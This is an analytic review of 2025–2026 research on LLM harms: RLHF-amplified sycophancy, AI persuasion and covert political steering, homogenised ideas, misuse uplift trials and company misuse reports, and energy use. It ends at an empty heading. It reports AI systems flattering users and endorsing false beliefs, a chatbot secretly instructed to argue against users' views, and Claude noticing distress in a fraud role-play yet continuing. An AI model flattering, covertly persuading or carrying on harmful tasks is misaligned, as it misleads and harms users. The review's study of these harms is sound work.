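When developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of replies, they usually have a second program, the reward model, learn to predict those choices. It then scores the LLM's new replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this can magnify a small bias among the raters. In the simplest case, where all replies that agree with a user's false belief get one score and all replies that correct it get another, their result reduces to:

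odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (q/(1 − q))^β

Here q is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that before training a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and that 60% of raters prefer agreement. After training, the model will agree 27% of the time if β = 1 and 65% of the time if β = 5, although the raters' bias is the same in both cases.

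The same formula shows that training on approval need not cause sycophancy. If most raters preferred corrections, training would make the model agree less. If the model never endorsed the false belief before training, there would be no agreement to amplify. In their experiments, however, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score.

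In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT praise trivial messages and endorse dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It attributed the behavior partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

The objection to sycophancy is based on the moral premise that anyone who gives advice owes an honest opinion, especially when bad advice would harm a third party. For example, someone whose chatbot says they were right to exclude a friend from a party may never apologise to that friend.

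Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. Because the study used only such posts, the human rate was zero by design, and any disagreement with the forum counted as sycophancy. Still, a model that sides with half of the people whom others have judged at fault is a poor source of criticism.

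Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, they discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7.

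| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling right after flattery | Decrease in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. In the live chat, flattery also raised participants' trust in the model by 8–9% and their stated likelihood of using it again by 13%. Labelling a reply as AI-written made participants trust it less but did not weaken its influence on their judgement, so telling users that the adviser is a machine would probably do little to protect them.

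The comparison group makes these effects hard to interpret. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the unflattering chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and scolding. Nobody had judged who was right in the real quarrels either, so some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising would have given bad advice.

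In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison instead. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the scolding in Cheng and colleagues' comparison contributed to their results, though the two studies measured slightly different things. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a neutral comparison would understate the effect of flattery.

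Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with an assigned chatbot about personal problems. Those given the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those given the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. The changes were small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

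### When flattery does not mislead

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour. The study covered about 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how much to invest, save or give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions then talked to a sycophantic chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

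An even more flattering version of the chatbot brought people together less but still did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the rest. For example, investors who hear three arguments for shares and two for savings may not have thought of the two for savings. But in a quarrel, the chatbot knows only what the user has said about the other person, so it has less to add.

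The two kinds of decision may also explain why studies disagree about whether users want to be flattered. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots on a personal problem, 55% chose the flattering one, mostly because it made them feel understood. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), users discussed policies or worked on emails with one of four versions of a model. They rated the version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and satisfying than the ordinary one, but did not rate openly flattering versions any higher. Which version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions.

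Companies may therefore have little reason to add flattery, but they have a commercial reason not to remove existing flattery. Users can reasonably ask for comfort, and there is nothing wrong with a chatbot comforting someone who has just been bereaved. The objection is much stronger when someone asks for an honest opinion and gets a pleasing one instead. Assessing the extreme case, in which a chatbot reinforces a delusion, requires evidence other than trials.

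### How persuasive models are

Some critics fear that models will become better than any human at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or person arguing for it, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The debaters among the human persuaders, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

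| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | Model's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost, and matched the model only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

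In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with a model or a professional fundraiser. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers followed up about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect on giving. The models' effect on political attitudes also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

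Whether this persuasion is manipulation depends on why it works. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations. Each claim might add some weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Both are ordinary persuasion, provided the claims are true. But people might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without assessing the claims, and a persuader who exploited that would be bypassing their judgement. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

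### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Another fear is that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to steer millions of users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of these people also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

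Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers calculated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and an open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

These results fit with Hackenburg and colleagues' because many participants never had a persuasive conversation. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the researchers had picked a topic that could come up naturally in many conversations and, after five weeks, added news stories and suggested questions about the economy.

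Rarity explains only part of the gap. The instructions increased the share of people who met at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If each argument had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect also had time to fade, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. The effect was larger among people who'd had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, but still well below that of the open conversation.

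Together, the two studies give more support to fears about anyone who can get people into a long conversation, such as fundraisers, fraudsters and campaigns that text voters, than to the fear that a company could quietly change voters' minds by altering its chatbot's instructions. People who received the hidden arguments also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that argued more forcefully would risk losing customers.

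A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. A company that secretly tried to change its users' political views would wrong them even if it failed, much as a bribe is wrong even if the official votes the other way.

### Better work and less variety

The uniformity objection is unusual because every user may benefit. Suppose a library asks four people how to use an empty room, and a judge scores each idea out of ten.

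| Person | Idea without a model | Score | Idea with a model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tool-lending shop | 6 | Repair café | 7 |
| Ben | Chess club | 5 | Repair café | 7 |
| Chloe | Repair café | 7 | Repair café with lessons | 8 |
| Dev | Recording studio | 4 | Homework club | 6 |

Everyone's score goes up, and the average rises from 5.5 to 7. But the library now has two basic ideas to choose from instead of four. If the fire officer rules out soldering irons, the library loses three of its four proposals.

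The moral premise is that people share an interest in variety, and that individuals and companies should not reduce it for their own convenience. Groups often solve problems better when members try different approaches before comparing results. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that LLMs reinforce dominant styles and marginalize other voices and ways of reasoning. But variety is not always valuable in texts that should be consistent, such as instructions for using an inhaler.

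In the best-known early experiment, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better and more original, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found the same problem in data from earlier experiments in which ChatGPT had made individual ideas more creative. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT, working separately, all called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Also in 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from a model. The suggestions made the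 Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. This loss differs from having fewer toys to choose from, because people may value their own way of describing a festival whether or not others find it useful.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) examines ideas from people with different language backgrounds and concludes that LLMs can neither reproduce nor sustain the creativity of such groups. The researchers measured variety with software that compares the meanings of English texts, and this software may miss differences a reader would notice. The writers in the study also worked alone, whereas colleagues who discuss their ideas may inspire one another or conform.

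The same study explains why uniformity could spread even if everyone knows about it. Each writer gets the whole benefit of a better story but bears only part of the loss of variety, which everyone shares. The study also cites research in which groups did better when their members were only partly connected. A team could apply this by having everyone write down their own ideas before anyone consults a model.

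### From paid volunteers to daily life

Velez and colleagues provide an unusually direct check on how far such experiments carry over to ordinary use, because they measured the effects of both a paid conversation and ordinary use in the same group of people. The paid conversation had about ten times the effect. Even their version of ordinary use made persuasion more likely than it would normally be, since they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

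This correction applies less to flattery. Basic income rarely comes up naturally in a conversation with a chatbot, but people who want advice about a quarrel raise the subject themselves. People also choose to ask chatbots for stories and ideas, which exposes them to whatever makes the output uniform. Trials of flattery and writing may therefore be closer to everyday use than trials of political persuasion.

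The experiments also differ from ordinary use in other ways. Cheng and colleagues turned away about half the people they recruited for the live chat, mainly to find those who remembered a suitable conflict. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, all the AI ideas came from one model, while ordinary users choose among several and word their requests differently, which may preserve some variety. Other differences could make the real effects larger. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots kept no record of a conversation after it ended, but many commercial ones retain information about their users for months, which may make them seem more understanding.

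Cheng and colleagues also did not measure the most important outcome, whether anyone apologised in real life. They asked people whether they were willing to make peace and had some of them write to an imagined friend or relative. A stronger test would follow people with a current quarrel for several weeks and ask the other person too.

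## Uplift trials and records of misuse: help for wrongdoers

Some users want a model's help to harm other people. Critics object that releasing a model makes a company a party to the frauds, break-ins and attacks that people commit with it. A model misused in this way does what its user wants, unlike the agents that attacked outsiders without instructions.

### The argument from complicity

The objection usually takes this form:

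1. Developers know that some people will use their models to commit serious wrongs.
2. A model makes some of these people more likely to succeed, or lets them do more damage.
3. Anyone who knowingly equips another person for a serious wrong, without a good enough reason, shares responsibility for it.
4. So developers share responsibility for wrongs committed with their models, unless the good that the models do is reason enough to release them.

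Developers can hardly deny the first step, because they publish reports about such misuse. Trials can test the second. The third is a moral premise that people already apply to sellers of other dual-use goods, which have both harmless and harmful uses.

A chain of shops that sells kitchen knives knows that someone will eventually stab a person with one. Few people blame the chain, because nearly all its customers only want to cook, it can't tell which ones don't, and an attacker could easily find another knife. These excuses don't always hold. A shop assistant who hears a customer threaten his wife and sells him the knife anyway is clearly at fault. The European Union requires businesses to report suspicious purchases of some chemicals that can be made into explosives, partly because such chemicals are harder to replace than a knife.

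A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers has less excuse than the knife seller. Users often type out their aims, and the company supplies fresh help with every reply, so it can refuse a request or close an account. But it handles far too many conversations for its employees to read, and many alarming questions are innocent, as when a nurse asks about fatal doses to avoid giving one. It seems fair to blame the company if it leaves out reasonable precautions, but not whenever someone gets past them.

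Developers can also reply that a criminal would otherwise use a rival's model. The availability of other drivers would not excuse a getaway driver. The reply matters more to a consequentialist, but if five companies release equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own made no difference, even though the five together gave criminals something new.

### Open release

Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer cannot see dangerous requests, refuse them or recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Like a knife seller, the developer doesn't know how each copy is used, but only because it chose to give up control. It therefore has to judge the risk before release, including the risk from tools others will later build around the model.

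Open release also has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Independent researchers can examine the model, a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company, and a few large firms have less power over everyone else. These benefits could easily justify releasing a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, but they are a weaker defence of releasing one that adds a lot.

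Companies that keep their models private don't have full control either. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributes more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic warns that the resulting models can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in accusing them, but the warning is plausible because copying Claude's answers does not copy any refusal filter on Claude.

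### How to measure uplift

The second step of the argument is about uplift, which researchers can define as:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other tools)

Here P means probability. The comparison matters because a model may give excellent instructions that its user could have found in a library.

Suppose 75 people attempt a difficult laboratory task with a model and the internet, and another 75 attempt it with the internet alone. Five succeed with the model and three without it, so the measured uplift is 5/75 − 3/75, or 2.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

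1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The margin is 7.2 points, so the true uplift could plausibly lie between −4.5 and 9.8 points. The model could have hindered people or more than tripled their chance of success. The researchers could truthfully report "no significant difference", but this would not show that there was no difference. They would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 4% to 6.7%.

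How much uplift matters depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Raising the success rate by one percentage point across 10,000 attempted frauds means 100 more successful ones. Across ten attempts to make a biological weapon, the same increase means only about a one-in-ten chance of an extra success, but that success could kill thousands. A trial can't measure how many people will try, and a model might increase that number by making the task look easier.

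### Biological weapons

Hagendorff's 2024 complaint that fears about pathogens lacked evidence was largely fair at the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. In one classroom exercise, chatbots gave non-scientists dangerous information, but the exercise had no control group. The research organisation RAND ran a better test, randomly assigning 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without an LLM, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But 15 teams are too few to rule out a large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023.

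Models then improved quickly on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher who worked on the largest laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. These results were a reason for caution but did not show that novices would succeed.

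LLMs helped novices a lot with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave biology questions and computing tasks to 57 novices, ten of them from subjects such as English and philosophy. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The laboratory trial had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the steps needed to make a virus. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

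Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. People with LLMs got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis of all the tasks together. It suggested that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but its interval also included no effect.

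In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that they and their colleagues read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that poor planning was also an obstacle in this trial. Many people had taken the trial as evidence that the main obstacle is hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach. But in one task, 60 people in the LLM group reached a planning step that required no laboratory skill, and 31 made choices there that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 completed the task. The models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make.

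This makes the trial less reassuring about current models. Better advice might have helped some of those 31 people, though others would still have failed in the lab. Only a new trial with novices could show how many it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing how to do something still mattered.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested planning instead of laboratory work. Non-experts played attackers planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased model from the start, some had only public tools, and some planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological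 weapons. Expert-quality instructions therefore don't always help people plan much better than they could with public tools.

Hagendorff's charge is now out of date, since researchers have done the comparisons he found missing. But their results don't establish that a model can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. Turner's (2026) review of this research, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focuses on how far such tests fall short of estimating real-world risk. For example, the tests don't measure how many people want to carry out an attack or whether the police would catch them first.

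### Hacking and fraud

Criminals and spies already use LLMs for hacking. Anthropic reports that a group it links to Russian espionage automated much of its work with Claude and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then stole login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also finds that attackers are moving from simple prompts to systems of several agents that act with little supervision.

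Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people. Its investigators can see what the attackers asked Claude to do, so their opinion carries some weight. But the company uses "uplift" to mean a gain in speed, scale or depth, and it judges that gain from individual cases without comparing them to similar attackers who had no model. Some of the attackers who used Claude might have managed with another company's model or ordinary hacking tools.

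A fraud case shows how hard it can be for a chatbot to refuse. A China-based company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to keep talking. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. This supports Anthropic's defence that it could not have known from any one request. That defence is weaker for a few conversations in which users mentioned serious illness or distress, because Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued to play the part.

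The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, mostly about fraud and extortion. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, 22,364 of about a million complaints involved AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses, or about 4%. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, and that the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low.

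Victims may not realise that a scammer used AI, and many never complain, so the true losses could be much higher. But AI didn't add the whole $893 million, because some of the victims who reported these losses would have lost money to a scammer without it. "AI" also covers cloned voices and fake videos, so the figure can't be attributed to LLMs alone.

### Influence campaigns

Governments and private companies also use LLMs to produce propaganda, but most of it seems to reach few people. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite political stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic examined got little visible response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation built around a supposed research institute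 in Israel. That operation also seems to have had a small audience.

A Russian campaign in Latin America did better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it five on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads, the highest rating for any operation the company has disrupted. However, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI usually did not see them using it to produce campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what the operators' fake research centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

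Anthropic similarly found that Claude-written propaganda reached the most real people through state-run radio, television and news sites that already had audiences. LLMs make propaganda easier to write, but a propagandist still needs an audience. The persuasion trials suggest that chatbots that talk to voters individually may be the greater danger.

### What counts of misuse leave out

Company reports describe misuse that investigators detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. Nobody knows how many cases the investigators missed, so the reports can't show how common misuse is. An increase in reported cases from one year to the next could mean that misuse has grown or that the company has hired more investigators. Misuse of open models is even harder to count, because people can run them privately without leaving records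 with any developer.

Companies also have an interest in how these cases look, because a report full of blocked attacks can make a company seem careful and its product powerful. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report. Many details rest on the company's account alone, but some have outside support. For example, the company opened its investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from independent investigators, who also helped identify the people involved.

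Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not regard these cases as evidence that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent, though raising alarm could also serve its interests.

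### AI-made election advertising

AI-made political advertising is easier to count, because someone usually pays to show the ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 elections, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The growth is less informative than it sounds because the 2024 base was small, with the ratio implying less than about $62,000 spent on such ads that year. The $187 million is also the cost of promoting the ads, and campaigns might have spent much of it on conventional ads if AI had not been available.

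Not all political ads made with AI are misuse. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI by October. Some used AI in place of stock footage, while one showed a Senate candidate in Texas giving a speech that never happened. Invented footage of a street wrongs nobody if viewers don't care which street it is, but a fake speech deceives voters and attributes words to the candidate that the candidate never said. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Many of these ads depend more on image and video generators than on LLMs.

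None of these figures shows whether the ads changed votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their effect was "yet to be seen". The election results can't show their effect either, because campaigns choose where to advertise, often where they already expect a close race. A campaign could test whether using AI made a difference by showing an AI-made ad in a random half of its areas and a conventional ad with the same message in the rest. Even if the two groups voted alike, voters who saw a fake speech could still object that the campaign had lied to them.

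### Observed, tested and forecast

The evidence for the factual premise varies with the kind of misuse:

| Misuse | Observed in use | Shown in trials | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Fake dating profiles, complaints to the FBI | Models can persuade people to give money | How much fraud models will add |
| Hacking | Data theft and espionage, often by agents | Agents can attack simulated networks | Widespread attacks by unskilled people |
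| Influence | Fake news sites, fake experts, undisclosed AI ads | Long conversations can change opinions | Changed election results |
| Biological weapons | Requests for help with dangerous research | Better answers on computer tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory | An attack that succeeds because of a model |

The complicity argument is strongest for fraud and hacking. Developers know that both are happening and can often intervene, so they are at fault if they don't take reasonable precautions. For biological weapons, the argument depends on a forecast, but the possible death toll is so high that even a small uplift could outweigh a model's benefits. The developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds such an uplift, but this isn't possible after an open release, so a developer planning one has a stronger duty to run the trial first.

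## Measurement of resources and work: energy, water, data labour and jobs

People who use chatbots place burdens on others even when they mean no harm. Power stations must supply the electricity, and somebody may have read descriptions of torture so that the model would learn to avoid producing them. The chatbot may also do work that a company used to pay a person for. Critics argue that people who gain little from the models should not bear these burdens. Researchers can measure most of them because they leave physical or financial records, but must first decide what to count.

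### What a figure for one prompt counts

The most detailed company figure comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that ran its Gemini assistant in May 2025. They put the median text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. The total has four parts:

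- 0.14 Wh for the AI chips
- 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory beside them
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods
- 0.02 Wh for cooling and the building's other overheads

Counting only the chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. Even the fuller figure omits the energy used by training, the user's device and the outside network that carries the prompt.

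The energy figure from Elsworth and colleagues is also a median, so it does not reflect how much energy the heaviest prompts use. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth prompt uses 20 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh but the average is about 2.2 Wh. They chose the median because a few heavy prompts would make an average unrepresentative of a typical user, which is reasonable. However, calculating total energy use requires the average across all prompts, which they do not report.

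Newer estimates for ordinary chat are similar. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same parts of the system. Five estimates for ordinary chatbot answers agreed to within a factor of 1.8. Energy use varies far more between tasks. The last column below shows the yearly total in terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillions of watt-hours) if a billion people did each task once a day.

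| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Yearly total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 0.12 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 0.44 |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 1.7 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 45 |
| One task given to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 55 |

The figure for agents is much less certain than the one for chat, because it comes from one person. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with a coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, and at each call the agent reread the material it had accumulated. Rereading accounted for about 96% of the tokens, and the text the model wrote for only 0.4%. Companies do not publish how much energy rereading takes, so his estimate of 170 kilowatt-hours has a range of 70 to 330.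 He says he uses these tools more than most people do.

Energy use also depends on the choice of model. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared open models that scored above 80% on a hard mathematics test. The chips running them used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

### Small uses and large totals

OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. If each used Google's 0.24 Wh, the yearly total would be:

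2.5 billion × 0.24 Wh × 365 = 219 gigawatt-hours, or 0.219 TWh

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 2,200 times the figure for the prompts. Much of that electricity runs websites, video and company records. The research firm Gartner, whose forecast Bahi cites, expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, with 31% going to servers built for AI. That share is about 175 TWh, or about 800 times the figure for the prompts.

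Google's figure could still be right despite this gap, because the 219 gigawatt-hours cover only one chatbot answering simple questions. They exclude training, agents, video and other companies' models. Ostrovsky adds that developers use many times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training of the models they release.

The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Cheaper answers attract more users and make demanding uses, such as agents, affordable. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Their share in 2025 was about 1.7%, based on the world total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

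These figures undermine the objection to individual use but support the objection to the companies' building plans. Electricity use is a weak reason to tell a friend not to ask a chatbot for a recipe. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to add 1% to its energy use. But a regulator who approves a gas-powered data centre is deciding about millions of uses at once.

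The total use of language models can be wrong even if no single use is, contrary to what a defender might argue. A thousand anglers can each take one fish harmlessly and together empty a lake. Blaming each user would achieve little. The sensible remedy for overfishing is a limit on the catch, and for data centres it might be a requirement to use clean power.

Heavy users of agents cause more emissions. A year of Hausfather's use would emit about 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is 8% of a typical American petrol car's annual emissions, or about half the emissions of one return flight between San Francisco and New York.

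Emissions figures also depend on the accounting method. Google's estimate of 0.03 grams per median prompt includes credit for the clean electricity the company buys. Based on the average electricity mix of the grids it draws from, the figure would be about 0.09 grams.

The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. It also thinks that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's energy by then, if companies and governments remove the barriers to adopting them. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) objects that most claims of climate benefit concern older kinds of AI and rest on weak evidence. The group is right that energy savings from software that runs a building's heating don't justify the energy a chatbot uses. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) goes further and calls for an end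 to massive spending on ever-larger data centres. Whether that would be wise depends on the value of larger models, which can't be judged from energy measurements.

### Water, air and electricity bills

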